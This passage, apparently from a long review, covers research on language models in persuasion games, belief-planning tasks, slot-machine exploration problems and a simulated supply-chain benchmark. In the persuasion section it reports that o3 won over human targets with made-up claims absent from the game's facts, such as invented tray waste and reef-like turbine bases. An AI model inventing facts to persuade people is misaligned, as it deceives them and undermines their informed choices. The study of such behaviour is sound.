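The exclusions were heaviest for o3 in REVEALED with targets' own values, where they removed 65 of 83 games. The 94% win rate there therefore comes from 17 wins in 18 games, possibly against only a few different people. Persuaders couldn't have influenced the exclusions, because the targets chose before hearing from them. But the remaining targets may be unusually careful readers, or people whose opinions happen to fit a simple sum of survey answers.

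These exclusions affect which comparisons hold up:

- **o3 against people in REVEALED.** With assigned values, o3's lead survives the Holm correction (p = 0.025). With targets' own values it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051), but it is clear if the analysis includes the excluded games.
- **o3 against people in HIDDEN.** In the planned analysis, o3's lead could be chance in both experiments. Including the excluded games makes it significant after correction with targets' own values, but not with assigned values.
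- **o3's own rise from 43% to 94%.** This survives correction in the planned analysis but is no longer significant when the excluded games count.

Moore and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that language models outperformed human persuaders "across all conditions", but in the revised abstract they describe o3's lead as significant only in REVEALED.

Both kinds of persuader also did significantly better in HIDDEN than the 7.5% baseline, but this means little with human targets because the baseline is for a target that follows the scripted rules. A person who picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time, about as often as human persuaders won with assigned values.

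### Why o3 did better with people

o3's higher scores in HIDDEN did not come from asking more, as the average counts per game show.

| Target | Persuader | Appeals, HIDDEN | Appeals, REVEALED | Disclosures, HIDDEN | Disclosures, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | People | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Scripted | o3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
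| Person with assigned values | o3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Person with own values | People | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

With targets who had assigned values, o3 asked almost no questions in HIDDEN and still won half its games. It asked more in REVEALED, where it could already see the answers. These targets behaved normally, yet o3 asked them even fewer questions than it asked the scripted target, so the scripted target's silence wasn't what kept it from asking.

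Human persuaders also asked for less information, which makes sense if targets were volunteering it. Targets disclosed about as many facts as before, although persuaders asked for far fewer. A target could reveal a preference, for example, by asking which option would be best for the environment.

Moore and colleagues explain o3's gain by distinguishing eliciting information from computing what to disclose. In REVEALED, which requires only computing, o3 beat people 65% to 22% against the scripted target. o3 therefore seems to struggle mainly with eliciting, and people more with computing. A partner who volunteers information removes much of the need to elicit it, which should help o3 more than it helps people. In HIDDEN, o3 did gain far more than people from human targets with assigned values, rising from 6% to 51% while people rose from 29% to 34%.

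Another of their analyses is evidence against this as the main explanation. For each conversation with a human target, they calculated what the scripted target would have chosen after the same disclosures. If o3 had learned the target's preferences and picked the right facts, the scripted target would usually have switched too. With assigned values in HIDDEN, it would have switched in only 2% of o3's games and 2% of the human persuaders' games. Moore and colleagues conclude that helpful targets can't be the whole explanation.

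This calculation probably underestimates what persuaders could do. If a person agrees early, the persuader has no reason to disclose the facts that a more stubborn target would need. That could be why o3 scored 17% by this measure in REVEALED, compared with 65% when it played the scripted target.

Some of the difference comes from how people choose. With assigned values, human targets chose as the scripted target would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they chose a different proposal that was equally good given what they knew. The scripted target keeps its earlier preference in a tie, but a person may go along with the persuader, in which case a single disclosure would be enough in the worked game from the previous section. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better for them, given all the facts, than the scripted target's would have been.

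o3 also used arguments that the scripted target would have ignored. In a game about school meals, it claimed that a wider choice of meals would lead children to waste up to a fifth of their trays. In one about ocean energy, it described turbine bases that act as reefs and a 2% share of revenue for restoring kelp and coral. The game's facts contain none of this. The targets had no way to check, and both of these chose o3's proposal.

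Moore and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have helped o3, whose messages were more than twice as long as people's, but their own analysis gives this little support. When they controlled for who the persuader was, the number of facts disclosed did not predict success, and longer messages were associated with fewer wins when values were assigned.

Replacing the scripted target with a person changed how much the target volunteered, how it settled ties and whether rhetoric could move it. Moore and colleagues did not test the first change alone, which would have required a scripted target that volunteered its preferences but still chose by the old rules. Their results show that o3 can persuade people while asking very little, but they do not show whether it would have won the original game if the target had volunteered its preferences.

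### What the results imply about theory of mind

Moore and colleagues think that o3 may understand other people only associatively, while people also understand each other causally. They point out that people asked a lot and then disclosed a few chosen facts, while o3 gathered less information and disclosed facts less selectively.

The experiments with human targets can't support this contrast alone, because human persuaders behaved similarly in them. They asked few questions, and their disclosures would rarely have persuaded the scripted target. Moore and colleagues don't conclude that these people lacked a causal understanding, and suggest instead that people reason this way only when they have to, because it takes effort. The evidence against o3 therefore comes mainly from HIDDEN with the scripted target, where o3 failed even though the task required this reasoning.

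The other possible explanations for o1-preview's scores, such as limits on planning or an unhelpful target, also apply to o3. Moore and colleagues also mention errors by the program that classifies messages.

### Producing beliefs without talking

In NCP-ExploreToM, Slater and colleagues had models move people and objects to produce beliefs. The test involves computing but not eliciting. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really at reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or two or three goals that must all hold at the end.

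The 600 tasks consisted of 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. In 440 of the tasks, at least one belief had to be false. Slater and colleagues also gave the models a question-and-answer version, with a story that already achieves the goal and questions about who believes what. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly.

| | False beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by answering questions | True beliefs, by acting |
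|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| People | 55% | not tested | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% | 86% |

GPT-5 outperforms people only on tasks that require producing a false belief. Tasks with true beliefs are a weaker test because everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often produce a true belief just by letting people watch. To produce a false belief, it has to keep someone from seeing a change. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, produced true beliefs almost as often as people did but succeeded on only one of the 440 tasks with false beliefs.

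Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about four in five of the question sets correctly but produced the same kinds of beliefs in fewer than half the tasks. The instructions told them exactly which beliefs to produce, so this wasn't a failure of initiative. They could follow a story someone else had arranged but often couldn't plan one. GPT-5 had no such gap, and in 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs by acting but failed the matching questions.

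The 40 human participants each attempted 15 tasks, after passing two practice tasks with feedback on each attempt. People did unexpectedly badly in a pilot that used only text, so Slater and colleagues added a picture of the rooms and let participants drag people and objects around in it. The human score therefore includes the benefit of an easier format, which makes GPT-5's lead more impressive.

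GPT-5's greater variation between settings is less informative because, for false beliefs, it is about what chance alone could produce with 88 tasks per setting. Slater and colleagues also caution that a model could succeed through shortcuts, and that the characters always go where the model sends them, though real people might not.

### Evidence from later models

Tests of models released after o3 suggest that models still have trouble getting the right information. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight models on tasks governed by standing rules that the models could learn by asking beforehand. The models solved between 15% and 24% of the tasks without the rules, and between 82% and 97% when the researchers supplied the rules. This gap is similar in kind and size to the one between HIDDEN and REVEALED.

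When the models were free to ask, six of the eight rarely asked about a rule. Requiring them to ask regularly made seven of them ask more questions, but only 6% to 10% of those models' questions were about a rule they would need. The share was higher, at 10% to 22%, for the four models that had asked to some extent on their own when they were free to choose. In this test, making a model ask did not fix its choice of questions. The MindGames menu avoided this problem by listing the useful questions.

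Language models have become better at tracking who knows what, but they still do worse than people. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of part of FANToM, a 2023 test in which models read a conversation that people join and leave, then answer questions about what each person knows. On the strictest measure, which requires every answer about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and people scored 87.5. The rerun used a smaller sample and a different grading method, so the comparison with the 2023 scores is approximate. Models did better on questions with two possible answers than on questions that asked them to list everyone who knew a fact, while people's scores in the original test were nearly the same across question types.

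## Slot-machine problems with hints, summaries and demonstrations

In the persuasion game, a model has to ask for information, understand the reply and build an argument on it. A multi-armed bandit problem involves no conversation, and the player only has to decide, again and again, whether to gather more information or use what it already has. Good methods for making this decision are short formulas, so researchers can give a model one part of the solution at a time and compare its choices with those of a program that follows the formula exactly.

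### Exploration, exploitation and two simple rules

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The player faces several machines, or arms, each with a fixed payout rate that the player doesn't know. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees whether it pays, but learns nothing about the others. The aim is to win as much as possible over a set number of rounds. A website choosing which advert to show has much the same problem. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists advertising and recommendation among the practical uses.

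Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploration means pulling another one to learn more about it. Exploring costs money when the other arm is worse, but a player who never explores may never find the best arm. Researchers often measure performance by regret, which is how much less the player's choices paid than the best arm would have paid on average.

The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each average and pulls the arm with the highest total:

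score of arm a = average reward of a + α × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the player has pulled arm a, and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The bonus is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as the player pulls it more.

Suppose a player has pulled three arms 20 times in total, and α is 1.

| Arm | Pulls | Wins | Average | Bonus | UCB score |
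|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The greedy rule pulls A, while UCB pulls C, which has never paid. Two losses are weak evidence that C is a bad arm, since even an arm that pays 60% of the time loses twice in a row 16% of the time. If C loses again, its score drops to 1.01 and UCB goes back to A. If C wins, its score rises to 1.34 and UCB pulls it again. The greedy rule will never return to C, because A has won six times and its average will always stay above C's average of zero.

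### Thirty-two ways to write the prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic study of language models on this problem. In its main version, the model chooses among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button pays 60% of the time and the other four pay 40%. This gap of 0.2 is hard to detect. After 20 presses each of the best button and one other, there is about a one in eight chance that the worse button has won at least as often.

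The prompt contains the rules and the history so far, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied it in five ways:

- The story is about pressing buttons or showing adverts.
- The framing is neutral or hints that the model should explore.
- The history is a raw list of rounds or a summary with the number of presses and average reward for each button.
- The model names one button or gives a probability for each.
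- The model answers at once or first writes out a chain of thought.

Five two-way choices make 32 prompt designs. The basic prompt uses the button story, the neutral framing and the raw history, and asks for a single answer with no reasoning. Each round needs a separate call to the model, so a full set of runs is expensive. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran all the designs with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 they tested only ten configurations of the button story, ten times each.

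Winnings over 100 rounds depend heavily on luck, so they also counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure if the model never presses the best button in the second half. Such a model can't correct its mistake, because it gets no further evidence about the button it has abandoned. The greedy rule had suffix failures in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had them in five of ten runs, and in more than 60% of a further 20 runs of 500 rounds.

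| GPT-4's prompt, 100 rounds | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 10 |
| Basic plus hint | 7 of 10 |
| Basic plus summary | 6 of 10 |
| Basic plus chain of thought | 5 of 10 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 3 of 10 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought, with a reminder to reason | 0 of 10 |

Only the last of these succeeded. Two other configurations, which asked for probabilities, also avoided suffix failures, but in both, GPT-4 spread its choices almost evenly until the end and made little use of what it had learned.

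Judged by winnings alone, the basic prompt would have looked better than the successful one. Its median score was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the successful prompt, on a scale where 0 means always pressing a bad button and 1 means always pressing the best. In some runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 settled on the best button early by luck and won a lot, while in others it hardly ever pressed it. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 earned much less than UCB with the basic prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not run the successful prompt for that long, so its long-term advantage is inferred from its failure rate.

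GPT-4 also did well without help on an easier problem, with four buttons and a gap of 0.5. It had no suffix failures with any version of the button story, although each version had only three runs. The greedy rule usually does well on that problem too, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 explored deliberately.

### Which ingredients mattered

No single addition to the basic prompt reduced GPT-4's suffix failures, so a researcher who tested the hint, the summary and the chain of thought only one at a time might have concluded that none of them was useful. The hint's result is also evidence against a simple initiative failure. If GPT-4 could do everything else and just hadn't thought of exploring, the hint should have been enough.

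Removing parts of the successful prompt supports a different conclusion, though with less certainty. One part is a reminder, a second request to reason step by step, placed at the end of the prompt because GPT-4 often ignored the first. Without the reminder, three of ten runs failed, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in five. But GPT-4 did play more greedily without it, pressing the button with the highest average in 93% of rounds, compared with 69% with the reminder. GPT-4 could evidently reason about the choice but often didn't until the prompt included the second request, which is close to an initiative failure.

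Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the summary more thoroughly, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each version. Suffix failures occurred in one run (3%) with the summary and five runs (12%) with the raw history. Chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in five, though the researchers describe the behaviour as fundamentally different. GPT-4 did spread its presses more evenly with the summary, but that isn't necessarily better. The UCB algorithm spread its presses about as unevenly as GPT-4 did with the raw history, and median winnings were higher without the summary. The claim that the summary matters therefore needs support from other experiments.

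They never tested GPT-4's successful prompt with only the hint removed, and the hint is slight anyway. The text they print calls the model "a bandit algorithm" but contains no advice about exploring, while the advertising version includes an explanation that a good strategy has to balance exploration and exploitation. The phrase may have led GPT-4 to use what it had learned about such algorithms, but an instruction to explore can't account for the success.

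The same help made GPT-3.5 worse. Its suffix failures rose from 50% of 20 runs with the basic prompt to 85% with the hint, summary and chain of thought, and the summary alone had the same effect. GPT-3.5 then pressed the button with the highest average in every round, and it left at least one button untried in nearly every run. A list of averages makes this greedy rule very easy to follow. Help that removes one difficulty can thus strengthen a bad strategy if the model has no better way to use the help.

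### Is the summary a reminder or a substitute?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The optimistic reading is that GPT-4 has the ability to explore reliably but needs a good enough prompt to use it. The pessimistic reading is that the summary did a part of the task that GPT-4 couldn't do, and that such a summary is harder to write for harder problems. For example, if the best advert depends on the visitor's age, location and interests, most combinations of advert and visitor will have occurred once or not at all, so a list of averages would be of little use.

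The two readings differ partly on whether GPT-4 could have worked out the averages itself. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this by giving models a raw history with the same number of results for each of five buttons and asking which button had the highest average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often chose the wrong button, and they tended to do worse as the history grew longer or the averages moved closer together. This is a capability failure, because the task required no exploration and the prompt stated exactly what to look for, and it explains part of GPT-4's trouble with raw histories.

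It has since disappeared for problems of this size. In a later version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini chose correctly every time. The pessimistic reading was correct for GPT-4 on this point but doesn't apply to its successors.

Harris and Slivkins also tested models on harder problems called contextual bandits, in which the best arm depends on additional information that changes from round to round. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse than linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight line to data, even when the real relationship wasn't a straight line. When GPT-4 could run code, it did better than GPT-5.2 on one of these problems, which suggests that the calculation was a large part of the difficulty.

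### Supplying the UCB quantities

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, went further and gave models most of the UCB calculation. They built 16 bandit problems with five or 20 arms, larger or smaller differences between arms, two kinds of reward and two kinds of description. They also built two contextual problems, in which the model recommends a film to each of a series of viewers, from a list of ten or 30. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and 9B, and two larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

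Each kind of help leaves the model with a different task:

| Help | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Raw history | Count, work out averages, judge how uncertain they are, and choose |
| Summary | Judge how uncertain each average is, weigh that against the average, and choose |
| UCB quantities (average and bonus for each arm) | Add two numbers for each arm and pick the largest total |
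| Demonstrations | Work out a strategy from five examples of UCB's play and apply it to new arms |
| Fine-tuning on UCB's play | Choose as before, but after training has changed the model itself |

Nie and colleagues compared all combinations of model and help by win rate. A combination wins a comparison if it earns significantly more than another on the same problem, and a draw doesn't count. The win rate therefore doesn't measure the share of problems a model solved. The UCB algorithm had a win rate of 90.6% on the ordinary bandit problems.

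| Win rate, ordinary bandits | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| UCB quantities | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Demonstrations, raw history | not tested | not tested | 27.5% | 39.1% |
| Demonstrations, condensed history | not tested | not tested | 50.2% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning, raw history | not tested | not tested | 65.6% | not tested |

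The summary helped the largest model most, which supports the earlier finding with GPT-4. The two Gemma models gained almost nothing from any help in the prompt and sometimes did worse. Like GPT-3.5, they seem to have been unable to use the numbers.

The UCB quantities were no better than the plain summary overall. This is surprising because a model given them could play exactly as UCB does by adding two numbers for each arm and picking the largest total in every round. Even Gemini Pro fell far short of that. It might have added wrongly, ignored the bonus, or identified the arm with the largest total but chosen another. Distinguishing these errors requires a test that scores the calculation separately from the choice.

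The effect of replacing the raw history with the UCB quantities depended on the difficulty of the problem. With five arms, it lowered Flash's win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% but raised Pro's from 48.0% to 67.6%. With 20 arms, it raised both, from 21.9% to 37.9% for Flash and from 43.0% to 51.6% for Pro. The gain was largest in the film problem, where Flash went from 0% to 46.4% and Pro from 7.1% to 64.3%. There the UCB quantities replace a regression on each viewer's tastes, which is far more work than taking an average. The help was greatest where it replaced the most calculation, which suggests that the calculation held the models back more than a lack of initiative did.

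Flash still explored little when given the bonuses. In the problems with win-or-lose rewards, UCB had pulled the best arm in 33% of rounds by round 100 and 65% by round 1,000, compared with 14% and 17% for Flash.

### Demonstrations and training

The demonstrations play the same role here as the example game that raised o1-preview's score in the persuasion game. The arms in the examples have different reward rates from the ones the model then faces, so it can't copy the answers. Five examples with a condensed history raised Flash's win rate from 34.8% with the summary alone to 50.2%. Nie and colleagues describe that history as a plain summary in one place and as including the UCB quantities in another, so it isn't clear how condensed it was. Examples from an easy problem with five arms also raised Flash's win rate on hard problems with 20 arms, from 34.0% to 43.0%, so the model must have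 learned something more general from them than which arm to pull.

Pro did worse with demonstrations. On the film problem, its win rate fell from 64.3% with the UCB quantities to 25.0% when the prompt also included examples. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's own step-by-step reasoning. If so, a model's failure after a demonstration is poor evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may do better without the demonstration.

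Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Flash reached 65.6% on the ordinary bandits, more than Pro reached with any help in the prompt, and 89.3% on the film problem, compared with 96.4% for the contextual version of UCB. This shows that Flash could learn to explore. It doesn't show that Flash could explore before fine-tuning, because training may have created the ability, as with the image networks that learned to rely on shape.

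The best format for fine-tuning also depended on the problem, with raw histories working better on the ordinary bandits and the UCB quantities working better on the films. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) likewise reports that models improved on bandits after training on expert play or through rewards, but cautions that earning more doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a robust way to explore.

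### Telling a model to explore

A direct instruction is the simplest test of an initiative failure, and the results are mixed. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, compared two prompts that differed in one sentence. One told the model to maximise its reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini models played games with three and five arms whose payout rates varied at random between 0 and 1.

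With the first wording, models often settled on a poor arm early. The second wording significantly improved exploration, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models. In a further test with two arms, GPT-4 kept up with UCB when the gap between them was 0.4 or more but struggled at 0.2. The instruction seems to have fixed the lack of exploration, but not the difficulty of telling similar arms apart.

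The hint helped less in the five-button study. Adding it to the basic prompt reduced GPT-3.5's suffix failures from 50% to 30%, but GPT-3.5's median winnings fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.17. The model tried more buttons but didn't make better use of the results.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested the effect of longer reasoning when the prompt stays the same. They distinguish random exploration, in which a player's choices vary, from directed exploration, in which the player prefers arms it knows less about. To measure exploration, they fitted each player's choices with a formula that includes a bonus for uncertainty, much like the one in UCB.

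On a problem with two arms and ten rounds, more reasoning increased directed exploration. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded the level of 45 human participants, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to it. On a longer problem, with four arms whose payout rates drifted over 300 rounds, reasoning still helped, but both models explored much less in this directed way than people did. Drifting arms have to be rechecked, so exploring well at the start isn't enough. The models' regret was sometimes similar to people's, so comparing only total winnings would have partly hidden the difference in exploration.

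*Failing to Explore* (2026) found the same early commitment in other tasks where a model has a limited number of tries. The models consistently did worse than simple programs that explored first and then exploited what they had found. When the task was to find the highest point on a landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often found a small peak and spent most of its remaining tries near it. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current ones.

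The most recent evidence comes from *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which tested five models on a simulated laboratory campaign. The simulation has 160,000 candidates, each with a four-letter code, and only 7% work. The model gets 60 measurements, four per round, and each reading has some random error. It can measure a new candidate or re-test one that looked good. At the end it names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value, which is at most 8.76. Unlike in an ordinary slot-machine problem, the model has to come up with the options itself, and the simulation rejects orders for candidates that don't work.

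Karim and Keon compared the models with a simple program that tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times. They tuned the number of re-tests after the runs, which gave the program an advantage that the models did not have. They used an artificial set of values, a real set for a protein called GB1 with the names scrambled, and a second protein.

| Player | Re-tests, artificial set | Final pick, artificial set | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
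|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Every model finished slightly behind the program on the artificial set. The differences on GB1 were much larger. GPT-6.1 Sol finished ahead of the program, though its lead may be due to chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 did very badly. In 60 measurements, they tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively.

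Karim and Keon then tried three kinds of help on the artificial set, using the three models that re-tested most. Neither a summary of past readings, similar to the one GPT-4 had needed, nor a note explaining how the values were built and where working candidates tend to cluster changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing sharply in all three models. On GB1, the same kind of list raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points.

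These models apparently re-tested so much because they couldn't easily find anything else worth testing. That is a different fault from GPT-4's trouble with averages, and it explains why the old remedy no longer worked. But for the list, a separate program fits the past readings and ranks the candidates by how good they are likely to be, so part of the gain may come from its predictions rather than from the reminder to explore. Showing the models the same candidates in random order would separate the two effects.

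Changing the wording had little effect. One change passed a test that Karim and Keon had specified in advance, but its effect almost disappeared when they repeated the experiment with new random draws. Longer reasoning did not fix the problem either, since Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements on re-tests when reasoning was switched on.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before a single round, yet in 78% of its campaigns on the artificial set it had measured its final pick only once. Karim and Keon replayed those campaigns and replaced the last four measurements with re-tests of its leading candidates. This recovered at most about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong candidate. By then it had dozens of candidates that it had measured only once, too many for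 four re-tests to sort out. Re-testing at the end helped much less than it would have along the way, as with o1-preview's late questions in the persuasion game.

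## Working out the right choice and making another

When a model pulls the wrong arm of a slot machine, it may have misjudged the arms, or judged them correctly and still pulled the wrong one. A hint or a summary can show which happened only indirectly, by changing the score. Some researchers instead score what a model works out separately from what it does.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues reported what they called a knowing-doing gap in language models tested on *BALROG* (2024), a set of games. One of the games is NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game in which a character who dies can't come back. Models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once, and often died from eating rotten food. When the researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly described the consequences.

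A weakness of this evidence is that a question about rotten food reminds the model of the danger, while nothing in the game may do so. The models may not have thought of the danger as they played, which would be an initiative failure that a hint can fix. To show that a model acts against what it knows at that moment, researchers need it to write down the right choice just before it acts.

### Computing the best arm and pulling another

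Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with Google's Gemma 2 27B in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The model played 64 slot-machine problems of 50 rounds each. The researchers instructed it to write out the UCB rule, which gives a bonus to little-tried arms, compute each arm's UCB score, and then act on those scores. It could use up to 2,048 tokens per round, eight times the study's usual limit.

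To score "knowing", Schmied and colleagues extracted the UCB scores from the model's text and compared them with the real ones. They counted the working as correct if the same arm came top in both. The numbers themselves did not have to match, because Gemma had trouble with logarithms and square roots. To score "doing", they sorted the model's choices into three groups:

- An optimal choice is the arm with the highest UCB score.
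- A greedy choice is the arm with the highest UCB score among those the model has already tried, when that is not the optimal arm.
- Any other arm counts as "other".

When Gemma's working was correct, it still made the optimal choice less than a quarter of the time. Its working was correct in 87% of rounds according to the main text and 89% according to the appendix. After correct working, it reportedly made the optimal choice 21% of the time and the greedy choice 58% of the time, though the introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. The 21% and 58% may instead be shares of all rounds, in which case they correspond to about 24% and 67% of the rounds with correct working.

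UCB divides by the number of pulls, so an untried arm has an infinite score and always ranks first. The greedy choice can therefore differ from the optimal one only while at least one arm is still untried. In most rounds, Gemma worked out that it should try a new arm and then chose one it had already tried.

This also means that the 58% counts the same mistakes repeatedly. An arm that the model avoids stays at the top of the list, and each round it stays there counts as another failure. A model that tried every arm once at the start could not, by this definition, make a greedy choice for the rest of the game. Gemma 27B did leave arms untried for long periods. In a related test with ten arms, it had tried only 65% of them after 50 rounds.

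When Schmied and colleagues made Gemma 27B try every arm at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. It could evidently choose well once it had some information about every arm.

The instructions told the model to act on its scores, so this was not a failure of initiative. It is also an odd capability failure, because picking the largest number on a list is much easier than computing the numbers. This failure may help explain why Gemini Pro performed worse than UCB even when Nie and colleagues gave it the UCB quantities.

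One possible cause is a tendency to continue patterns. Schmied and colleagues gave models histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly. Gemma 2B, the smallest version, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even though a better one was in the history. Gemma 27B did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the arm with the best reward so far. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from the models' original training, in which they learned to predict how a text continues.

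### What reinforcement learning changed

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 9B this way on slot-machine problems. The models wrote their own reasoning before each choice, so training could strengthen useful reasoning as well as good choices.

Both models then lost less reward by choosing bad arms. With ten arms, the share that Gemma 2B tried fell early in training but ended 12 percentage points higher than before. The model also copied frequent arms less. When the history contained few repetitions, the share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a bonus reward during training for trying a new arm raised the share of arms tried further, from 50% to 70%.

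Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model, then trained the two smaller ones and reported that those models played better after training. The improvement could also come from better calculations, with no change in how often the model acts on them. To settle this, they would need to repeat the UCB test on the same model before and after training.

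The written reasoning mattered for training. Without it, the trained Gemma 2B barely reached the level that the untrained model reached with written reasoning.

The training also worked in noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who moved at random, Gemma 2B's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75, but it reached only 0.45 if the prompt did not list the legal moves. Part of the success depended on listing the options, as with the menu in the persuasion game.

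### Why the reference player should not know everything

In a slot-machine problem, researchers can calculate what a good rule would do in every round. In most practical tasks they can only compare the model's total result with another player's, so the comparison depends on what that player knows.

Suppose a shop is waiting for goods to arrive by ship. The available signs together imply a 20% chance that the port will close. If it closes, the shop loses $1,000 in sales. Flying the goods in avoids the loss but costs an extra $300 whether or not the port closes.

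Relying on the ship costs 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 on average, so it is the better choice for anyone who has only the signs. An all-knowing player flies the goods in only when the port will close, which costs 0.2 × $300 = $60 on average.

| Player | Average cost | Excess over all-knowing player | Excess over fair reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the future | $60 | $0 | – |
| Fair reference: estimates 20%, uses the ship | $200 | $140 | $0 |
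| Estimates 20%, flies the goods in anyway | $300 | $240 | $100 |
| Misreads the signs as 50%, flies the goods in | $300 | $240 | $100 |

Even the shop that does everything right seems to waste $140 when compared with the all-knowing player. It loses that money because it can't know the future, and no better decision could have avoided the loss. For the shop that estimates the risk correctly but flies the goods in anyway, the comparison gives $240, which is the unavoidable $140 plus the $100 it lost by not acting on its own estimate. Comparing this shop with a reference player that has the same information gives only the $100.

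As the last row shows, even a fair reference can't distinguish the shop that misread the signs from the shop that ignored a correct estimate, because their costs are the same. The first shop made a sensible decision given its mistaken estimate. To tell the two apart, researchers also need a record of each shop's estimate.

### A simulated import business

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) combines a fair reference with a record of beliefs. A model handles ordering for an electronics importer for 26 weeks, with the goal of keeping total costs low. Six things can change without the model being told: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the model gets a report with unreliable signs of these changes, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like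 the first week of a real closure.

The model can order by sea for about $4 a unit, which takes three weeks or more, or pay $15 a unit for air freight that arrives the next week. Every unit of demand it can't meet costs $20. It has to write down its reasons each week before the simulation moves on. Nothing it does affects the hidden changes, so every player can face the same sequence of events.

The reference player receives the same weekly reports as the model. It keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates it as new signs arrive. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the action from a short list that has the lowest average cost. Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference player also knows the true probabilities behind the events and the signs, while the model gets only a description in words. Part of a model's shortfall may therefore come from not knowing,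 for example, how long port congestion usually lasts.

A much simpler player provides the lower end of the scale. It tops up its stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the signs. The skill score shows how far the model gets from the simple player's cost to the reference player's:

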